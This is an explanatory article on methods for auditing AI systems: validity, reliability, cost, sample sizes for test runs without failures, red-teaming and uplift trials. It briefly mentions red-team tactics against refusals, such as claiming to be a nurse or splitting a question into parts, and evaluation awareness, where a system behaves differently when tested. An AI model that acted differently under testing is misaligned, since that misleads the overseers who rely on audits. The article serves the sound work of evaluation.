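# Choosing Test Methods for AI Audits: Validity, Reliability and Cost

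## What an AI audit measures, and what makes a measurement good

An AI audit is an assessment, by someone outsiders expect to report impartially, that supports or refutes a stated claim about an AI system. The claim may concern what the system can do, how often it fails or whether a safeguard holds. Regulators, insurers, business customers and the public all have an interest in such claims, but they usually can't check them because AI developers keep many of the relevant details confidential. AI auditing borrows from older kinds of inspection. Mökander (2023) writes in *Auditing of AI* that AI auditors have much to learn from financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences.

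People use the word "audit" loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the system around an AI model as well as the model itself. Fewer than half used the term "auditor", and most of those gave no indication of the auditor's position or qualifications. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by contrast, reserve the word "audit" for the most capable systems to work by third parties with deep access to non-public information.

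Developers' own staff, contractors, government institutes and independent bodies all carry out AI audits. Staff know the system best, but their employer controls what they examine and publish. Contractors get some inside access, but the terms may restrict what they can disclose and when. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in those tests. Researchers with no contract can publish what they like but often have access only to the public product. An internal team meets the definition of an auditor only if it is independent enough of the product team for outsiders to expect an honest report.

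### Searching for failures and checking a claim

An auditor might need to find out whether a pharmacy chain's customer-service chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on vast amounts of writing. It is meant to answer questions about orders and opening hours, but customers also ask it about medicines.

An AI audit can search for problems of any kind or test a specific claim. For the first, an auditor might ask pharmacists, parents and people with chronic illnesses to try the assistant, then list the failures they find, some of which nobody had anticipated. For the second, an auditor might take a claim from the company's sales material, such as that fewer than 1 in 100 answers about medicines are dangerous, and measure the rate of dangerous answers to check it. Davis and colleagues call these two functions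 "risk exploration" and "risk determination". *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) places them at opposite ends of a scale that runs from exploratory work, to a fixed list of harms, to a single harm, to one defined metric.

Audits with different purposes need different designs. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific measure of bias. These audits produce results that people can compare across companies, but they are poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. Exploratory testing inside a company before release is better suited to finding new forms, but its results are harder to compare across companies.

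One dangerous answer is enough to show that the claim "the assistant never gives dangerous answers" is false, however the tester found it. But when testers go looking for dangerous answers, the number they find doesn't show how often ordinary customers would get one, even if they find fifty.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim someone draws from it, including claims about behaviour outside the test. It depends on both the result and the claim, so the same quiz score might be decent evidence that an assistant knows some pharmacology but poor evidence that it is safe for customers to use.

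Much of the difficulty arises before testing starts. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: a background concept, a systematised concept, a measurement instrument and the individual measurements. "Dangerous medical advice" is a background concept, and people will disagree about what it covers. A systematised version might be "an answer that, if a typical customer followed it, would create a serious risk of injury or would delay urgent care". The instrument is then a set of questions plus a scoring guide, and the measurements are the scores on particular answers. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. An auditor who does this never decides whether a correct dose counts as dangerous when the customer has mentioned kidney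 disease, so two judges will score that answer differently.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property its users say it measures. A scoring rule that passes every answer containing "see a doctor" measures only whether that phrase appears. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a similarly crude error from a study of ten benchmarks (standard test sets) for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. The usual evidence for construct validity is that scores correlate with other measures of the same property but not with measures of different properties, such as politeness.

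*Content validity* depends on how much of the relevant subject a test covers. For example, two hundred questions about adult painkillers leave out children's doses, pregnancy and drug interactions. Caban also cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulators, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evasion of human oversight or self-replication.

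*Criterion validity* is the degree to which scores agree with an outside standard that people already trust. For the pharmacy assistant, that standard could be the judgments of a panel of physicians who read a sample of real customer conversations. Such a standard isn't always available. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) drops criterion validity from its framework because no accepted gold standard exists for the properties it considers.

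*External validity* concerns whether a finding carries over to other people, settings and times. Testers write in full sentences, unlike a frightened parent at two in the morning. Auditors often use a second language model to play the customer. Caban describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which these simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. A system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

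### Reliability

Reliability is how closely results agree when someone repeats a test on the same assistant with different items, judges, testers or runs.

Items are the questions in a test. A different set of 200 questions on the same topics will give a somewhat different score, and rewording the same questions may also change it. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which extra spaces, different punctuation or reordered examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

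Judges are the people or models who decide whether an answer counts as a failure. When failures are rare, raw agreement between judges overstates their reliability. If two judges each mark 5% of answers as dangerous at random, they still agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of answers, so observed agreement of 92% is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two fixed judges, gives (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban picked the papers by topic and prominence, so that share is a rough indication for the field.

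When a test involves conversation with the system, the results depend partly on the tester, because one pharmacist pushes harder than another. Simulated customers also affect results. In an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

Runs differ because language models choose their words partly by chance. Auditors can remove nearly all of this randomness through a setting called temperature, but Lin points out that the setting with the most repeatable answers may be the least like ordinary use.

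Adding more of one part of a test does not make up for noise in another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the error in a score into parts that come from questions, judges and runs. It shows that when a judge happens to favour one system over another, only adding judges, not questions, reduces the resulting error. Many published comparisons contain no estimate of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

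### Two ways for a test to fail

Suppose the pharmacy chain is choosing between two versions of its assistant, and the auditor gives each a multiple-choice medical quiz three times. Later, physicians read a large sample of real conversations. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Quiz, run 1 | Quiz, run 2 | Quiz, run 3 | Dangerous answers in real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 91% | 92% | 91% | 6% |
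| Version B | 84% | 85% | 84% | 1% |

The quiz gives repeatable results, but it favors the wrong version. Version A knows more medicine, so it attempts dosage questions that version B refers to a pharmacist. Repeating the quiz would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong choice. Lin compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives the same maximum reading every time but provides almost no information about the water's temperature.

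Suppose a physician poses as a customer and holds 20 realistic conversations about medicines with one version of the assistant. This test directly measures the property of interest. If the version gives dangerous advice in 5% of such conversations, the physician has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no failures, a 38% chance of seeing one, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. Repeated audits of an unchanged assistant would therefore report failure rates of 0%, 5%, or 10% or more. A much safer version, with a true rate of 1%, would show no failures in 82% of audits, so a result of no failures is weak evidence for distinguishing the two versions. The average over hundreds of such audits would be accurate, but the company is paying for only one audit.

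Koh's *Current LLM Evaluations Do Not Sufficiently Measure All We Need* states that a measurement must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable measurement can still be invalid.

### How reliability limits validity

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for examinations and questionnaires, expresses that rule as a formula. It treats every observed score as a true score plus random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores across the compared systems that comes from real differences between them. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is random error, to 1, when none of it is.

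Let X be the test score and Y the criterion, here the physicians' verdict on real conversations. If the errors in X and Y are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they widen the spread of both sets of numbers without making them move together. The observed correlation is therefore the correlation between the true scores, shrunk by a factor that depends on the two reliabilities:

$$r_{XY} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}$$

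A correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation has a ceiling:

$$r_{XY} \le \sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}$$

If a test has a reliability of 0.49 and the criterion is perfectly reliable, the correlation between them can be at most √(0.49 × 1) = 0.70. Criteria are seldom perfectly reliable. If the physicians' verdicts have a reliability of 0.64, the maximum drops to √(0.49 × 0.64) = 0.56. An auditor who observes a correlation of 0.56 may then judge the test mediocre, even though it measures exactly the same thing as the verdicts.

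Fluency ratings of second-language speakers in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) can be checked against the limit. A single rater had a reliability of 0.371 and the average of 80 raters had 0.979, which gives a limit of √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60. The measured correlation between one rater and the consensus was 0.62. This small excess does not contradict the rule, because noise in a finite sample can push an observed correlation above its theoretical limit, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes.

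The formula accounts only for random error, so a test with a high ceiling can still mislead. The medical quiz has a ceiling near 1 but ranks the two versions in the wrong order. The formula also applies to a set of systems, and its result depends on how much they really differ. The same test will look reliable across twenty very different assistants and unreliable across five nearly identical ones. An auditor judging a single assistant has no correlation to compute and instead needs the margin of error around its failure rate, as with the physician's 20 conversations.

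### Cost

Both remedies, more repetition and more realism, raise the cost of a test. Cost here means the money, time, expertise and access that a test requires, and the risk of harm it creates.

Of the resources an audit needs, money is the easiest to count. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM, a broad benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of specialised processor time for the open ones. Older language tests ran on a laptop within a few hours. Expertise can be scarcer than money. Davis and colleagues quote an account of a radiology audit in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong.

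Access also burdens the developer, which has to let outsiders see confidential material. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and audits at higher levels tend to cost more because the auditors take fewer of the company's statements on trust. They regard the top two levels as not yet feasible. Testing can also cause harm. The most realistic test of the pharmacy assistant would be to release it and count the resulting injuries. Medicine faces the same problem, and Weidinger and colleagues point to its solution of requiring staged testing before a drug reaches vulnerable patients.

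### The methods in outline

An *automated test* is a fixed set of tasks or prompts that software runs and scores. For the pharmacy assistant, it might be 500 written questions about medicines. A program sends the questions, collects the answers and scores each one by applying a rule or using a second language model as a judge. Most benchmarks are automated tests.

In *red-teaming*, testers look for failures by acting as adversaries and adapting to the system's responses. A tester who gets a refusal might claim to be a nurse, split the question into harmless-looking parts or ask again ten messages later. Bogen notes that looking for unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of people who are free to choose their own approach, while testing a particular safeguard may work better with specialists and a set protocol. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that they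 got the system to fulfil under a stated counting rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) judges this rate like any other measurement, by whether the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure.

Several methods lie in between. An *automated auditor* is an AI agent that devises scenarios, converses with the system under test and reports on its behaviour. It could, for example, play hundreds of different customers overnight. Human auditors can also set the system long, multi-step tasks, or give experts software that drafts attacks and sorts the results.

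An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without the AI system. The auditor could describe symptoms to two randomly chosen groups, let one consult the assistant, and count how many people in each group decide correctly whether to seek urgent care. This design adds another kind of validity to check, which is whether access to the AI caused the difference between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this internal validity.

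## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

The pharmacy assistant's auditor has to decide which claim to test before choosing one of these methods. Suppose the chain wants to tell customers that fewer than 1 in 100 answers about medicines are dangerous. A few hundred suitable questions could support that. If the chain wants to advertise the assistant as safer than the version it replaces, the auditor has to detect a difference between two small rates, which can take several thousand questions. And if the chain claims that nobody can get the assistant to explain how to forge a prescription, no fixed list of questions, however long, will establish it.

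The claim also needs a stated unit, such as the prompt or the response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt (the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%) but not a rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

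An auditor who picks a threshold after seeing the results can pick one that the system passes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends specifying the standard of evidence before testing where feasible. It offers no universal accuracy threshold. The assessor has to justify the standard based on the claim, the severity of an error, whether the damage is reversible, and the alternatives available.

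### What a run without failures shows

Most of the arithmetic below comes from Kaur's single-author paper from the research laboratory of the security company APIsec. Its contribution is to apply existing statistics to AI safety tests that use a fixed set of prompts. The failure rates in it are assumed rather than measured.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) frames certification as a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the system's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and certifies the system only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. The auditor can err by certifying an unsafe system, which is called *false certification*, or by withholding a certificate from a safe one.

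If a system fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

A system that fails once in 100 prompts has a 37% chance of passing 100 prompts cleanly. To push that chance below 5%, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The table gives Kaur's results and the chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

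| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

So AdvBench is more than large enough to test for a failure that happens once in 100 prompts, but nearly useless for one that happens once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is too few even for a failure that happens once in 1,000 prompts.

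An auditor who has already finished a clean run can use the same formula backwards, to find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This rule, called the *rule of three*, gives 3/520 = 0.58% for no failures in 520 independent prompts. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that any system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. The physician from the previous section who holds 20 conversations and sees no failures can rule out only rates above about 14%.

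Doctors and medical researchers have used the rule for decades. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in a well-known 1983 article, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. The 1995 paper gives the approximation for samples larger than 30. The bound is easy to misread as an estimate, though. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs calls for companies to use the rule for some side effects that never appeared in trials, and this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. A small trial gives a high bound even for a very safe drug.

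Requiring zero failures also makes the second kind of error common. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than the 1 in 100 the pharmacy chain needs, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 prompts. If the auditor allows one failure, the binomial formula shows that 473 prompts are needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and the good system then passes 92% of the time. The auditor has to fix the number of prompts and the number of allowed failures before the run. Adding prompts until the result looks good would invalidate the 5% limit, unless the auditor uses a stopping rule designed for checking results repeatedly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops such a rule for kinds of failure not yet seen.

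### Weighing two rival failure rates

False certification takes account only of how often a bad system would pass. To know how far a clean run should change anyone's mind, the auditor also has to ask how often an acceptable system would pass. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, with the acceptable rate usually set at half the elevated one. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean run is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate:

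$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the pre-test odds that the system has the elevated rate by the ratio Λ₀ gives the post-test odds. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

If all 520 prompts come back clean, the likelihood ratio for an elevated rate of 1% against an acceptable rate of 0.5% is 0.07, so even odds become about 14 to 1 in favor of the acceptable rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the elevated rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

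If the auditor wants the ratio to fall to some target τ, the number of clean prompts needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u - p_s}$$

Halving the odds that a system's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes 138 clean prompts, and cutting them tenfold takes 458. Requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of false certification below 5%, but that result cuts the odds by a factor of only 4.5, because a system with the acceptable 0.5% rate would pass all 299 only 22% of the time.

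The number of prompts required grows in proportion as the failure gets rarer, until nobody can afford to run them. If an auditor can run at most 100,000 prompts, a run with no failures can't halve the odds that the model has the elevated failure rate once that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger prompt sets and look for a different kind of evidence.

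### How the cost of error sets the standard

How small τ should be depends on what the two errors cost. Let *L* be the *loss ratio*, the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the system is the better choice when the expected loss from release is no larger than the expected loss from delay. That happens when the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1/*L* or less. Since those odds equal the prior odds *O*₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the test has to reach

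$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so τ = 1/100. The regulator then needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Requiring 915 prompts without a failure would reject nearly every system at the 0.5% rate the regulator calls acceptable, because such a system would pass only about 1% of the time. Counting the failures is more sensible. At these rates, each failure roughly doubles the odds that the system has the elevated rate, and it takes about 139 more clean prompts to offset it. A system that fails once in 200 prompts would produce about 15 failures in 3,000 prompts. Offsetting those takes about 2,085 prompts, which leaves 915. The realistic budget for such a system is therefore about 3,000 prompts, though a much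 safer one could pass with far fewer.

The prior odds matter as much as the loss ratio, and people will disagree about them. If the developer's record justifies prior odds of 1 to 10 that the assistant is unsafe, 458 clean prompts meet the same regulator's standard. A sceptic who starts at 10 to 1 would want 1,372. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a prior can change the result, using the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that was given to 167 patients with no serious reactions. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and an analysis that starts from a similar expectation for the new one gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

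They argue for using everything known instead of falling back on a cautious-looking bound. That is good advice when the new product resembles the old one, but it's riskier for an AI system, because retraining can change behaviour in ways no one would predict from the earlier version's record, and because the developer has an interest in a favourable prior. An auditor who uses a prior can publish the prior odds and the loss ratio next to the plain rule-of-three bound, so that readers with other views can redo the calculation.

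The loss ratio also leaves out the cost of the test itself. In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) propose choosing the evaluation with the highest expected value of information after subtracting the harm it does and the resources it uses. They intend this as a way to think about the choice, and they leave the testing team to estimate the terms.

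### When one failure outweighs a clean run

Whether one bad answer is stronger evidence than hundreds of good ones depends on how common the failure is supposed to be, although people often assume that it is. The table uses Kaur's formulas for 520 prompts to show how much each result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate vs acceptable rate | No failures | Exactly one failure |
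|---|---|---|
| 1% vs 0.5% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% vs 0.25% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% vs 0.05% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% vs 0.005% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

For rare failures, the common assumption is right. Suppose the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts barely changes the odds between the two rates, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher one. If the lower rate is still half the higher one, the two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about 1.33 in 1,000, and above that the clean run is the stronger evidence. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

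Kaur presents this as a correction to critics of benchmarks, noting that at a 1% rate a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. But at that rate both results support the same conclusion. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests the lower rate. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only in the narrow range between about 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

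The points above apply to claims about rates. A single failure is enough to disprove a claim that the assistant *never* explains how to forge a prescription, so the only remaining doubt is whether that failure is genuine. If the scoring procedure wrongly reports such a failure 5% of the time, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the assistant can explain the forgery by up to 20, so it is worth reproducing the answer and having a person read it.

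### Showing that one version is safer than another

Suppose the old version of the assistant gives dangerous answers to 4 of 520 questions and the new version to none. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the new version's rate, which supports the claim that it answers fewer than 1 in 100 questions dangerously. The results don't show that the new version is safer than the old one. If the two were equally safe, each of the four failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and all four would come from the old one about 1 time in 16.

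Kaur calculates that an auditor needs 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 520 prompts per version, the chance of detecting the drop is 22.6%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for a single system takes only 299 prompts.

Auditors can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same questions and comparing the answers question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the sample size for such a paired test:

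$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two *z* values come from the error rates the auditor will accept (1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% two-sided false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection). ω² measures how much the true gap between the versions varies from question to question, σ² measures how much each version's answers to the same question vary at random, and *K* is the number of times each version answers each question. In Miller's worked example, with ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

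Pairing works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring more questions. Asking each question several times also helps. Miller finds that, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten shrinks the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers is worthwhile.

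When failures are rare, the gain from pairing depends on whether the two versions fail on the same questions. In the comparison of 1% with 0.5%, if the old version also fails every question that the new version fails, about 1,230 shared questions would be enough instead of 3,679. If their failures don't overlap, pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed.

### Claims that a system cannot do something

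A success in testing shows that the system has an ability, but a failure may only show that the testers tested it poorly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a software benchmark. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better procedure. The model then exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several.

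More prompts of the original kind would only have measured the 5% more precisely. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that when someone claims a model can't do something, the claim is only as strong as the effort made to get the model to do it. The evidence for such a claim is therefore a record of who tried, for how long, with what tools, and whether they had advantages that a real attacker would lack. The advantages Barnett and Thiergart mention are access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to train the model specifically for the dangerous task.

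An auditor can usually narrow the claim to one that an audit can support, such as "Three security specialists with two weeks and a version without safety training did not get the assistant to produce a usable forged prescription." This is reassuring about attackers who are no more skilled and no better equipped than the testers. It doesn't cover a hostile government, or a system that acts on its own and uses abilities its testers never found.

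### What the calculations assume

The sample sizes for clean runs all assume independent trials. If an auditor writes 520 prompts by filling in 20 templates, the system will tend to pass or fail whole groups of them together, so the run provides less information than 520 separate prompts would. This problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. In red-teaming, where each attempt builds on the last, Kaur counts an entire campaign as one trial.

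They also assume a *fixed scoring rule*. A stricter judge counts more answers as failures, so the rate is a property of the system and the judge together. If a judge correctly flags a share TPR of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, Feng and colleagues show that a tolerated failure rate α corresponds to a flagged rate of

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

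Suppose a judge never flags a safe answer but catches only 60% of the dangerous ones. If it flags none of the answers to 299 questions, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 1%, but the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%. The auditor has to estimate how often the judge flags safe answers and how often it catches dangerous ones from a sample that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty.

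The hardest assumption to meet is that *the test prompts represent use*. A run with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate for the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. Without an argument connecting those prompts to real ones, it places no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all occur on kinds of prompts the auditor didn't test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic, though they weren't meant to, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

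Even when a test matches real use perfectly, what it shows about an agent that works through a task in stages depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. The auditor starts the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all forty times. They calculate how many attempts at a step the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the number is at least 169. If the agent keeps its progress, the number is only 10. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any step in real use than it did from the auditor's prepared starting points, an assumption the audit does not test.

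## Comparing methods by cost and realism

An auditor can make a test more like real use, but realistic tests usually cost more. Wei's *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* describes how RAND, an American research organisation, ranks test methods in four levels. Each level is closer to what people would really do with the system, and takes more money, time and expertise. At the first level, a model answers multiple-choice questions, like those in the pharmacy assistant's medical quiz. At the second, it answers open-ended questions. The third level consists of long tasks, in which the model has to complete many steps towards a goal, such as going through a customer's prescriptions, spotting a bad combination and arranging a replacement. The fourth consists of uplift trials.

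SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on a narrower question, whether AI makes biological attacks easier. From weakest to strongest, its four tiers are arguments from first principles, tests of a model on a computer, uplift trials in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses involving AI. The second tier includes RAND's three lower rungs, along with experts questioning a model by hand. SecureBio builds second-tier tests itself, so it has a reason to defend them, but it still calls trials more convincing.

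An auditor also needs to know which method suits a given claim, which neither ranking shows. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, comes closer because it describes what each method is for. Benchmarks compare systems at scale and over time, red-teaming is good at finding new risks, and controlled trials measure effects on people. However realistic, a trial in which people decide whether to seek urgent care would not test the claim that nobody can get the pharmacy assistant to explain how to forge a prescription. Even the most realistic method is only a proxy for real-world outcomes. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that biological evaluations of AI, including uplift studies, don't directly measure biological risk.

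### What each method costs

The prices in the table below come from six sources. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports what the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent on evaluating older models. For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), *EarlyEval* (2026) and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) give the cost of one pass through one or more benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* is a grant notice. A post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, gives the cost of two biology benchmarks and of the laboratory trial described further down. The post's writer worked on that trial.

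| What the money buys | Cost | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model through a set of standard benchmarks | $109 (GPT-4o), $345 (o3-mini) | Undated; models from 2024–25 | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| One agent through GAIA, a test of general assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
| One agent through eight agent benchmarks | About $800 (median) | March 2026 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
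| One agent through SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding test | Over $2,200 for the most expensive model | September 2026 | *EarlyEval* |
| One agent trying to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 | April 2026 | Hugging Face |
| A study of how experts perform on a virology test | $37,000 | March 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Building a biology benchmark | $0.4 million (estimate) and $2.9 million | February 2026 | METR |
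| A laboratory uplift trial with 153 people | $1.9 million | February 2026 | METR |

A single attempt at an agent task is often cheap. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Measuring how much results vary from run to run costs more because it requires repeated attempts. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000.

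The cost of running GAIA varies widely with the choice of model and the software around it, and paying more doesn't reliably improve performance. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

Expert time is harder to price. The $37,000 grant supported one study in which a group of experts took one test, which gives a rough idea of the cost but not an hourly rate.

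SecureBio estimates that building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift trial large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. In METR's figures, however, one of its two benchmarks cost more than the trial. But an auditor can rerun a finished benchmark on the next model for a small fraction of what it cost to build, while a new trial needs new participants and weeks of laboratory time. METR replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, so the money spent building one buys only a short period of use. SecureBio's estimate of millions for a trial looks about right, because one that cost $1.9 million turned out to be too small.

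### A realistic trial with an unclear result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked towards set goals without instructions or guidance for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

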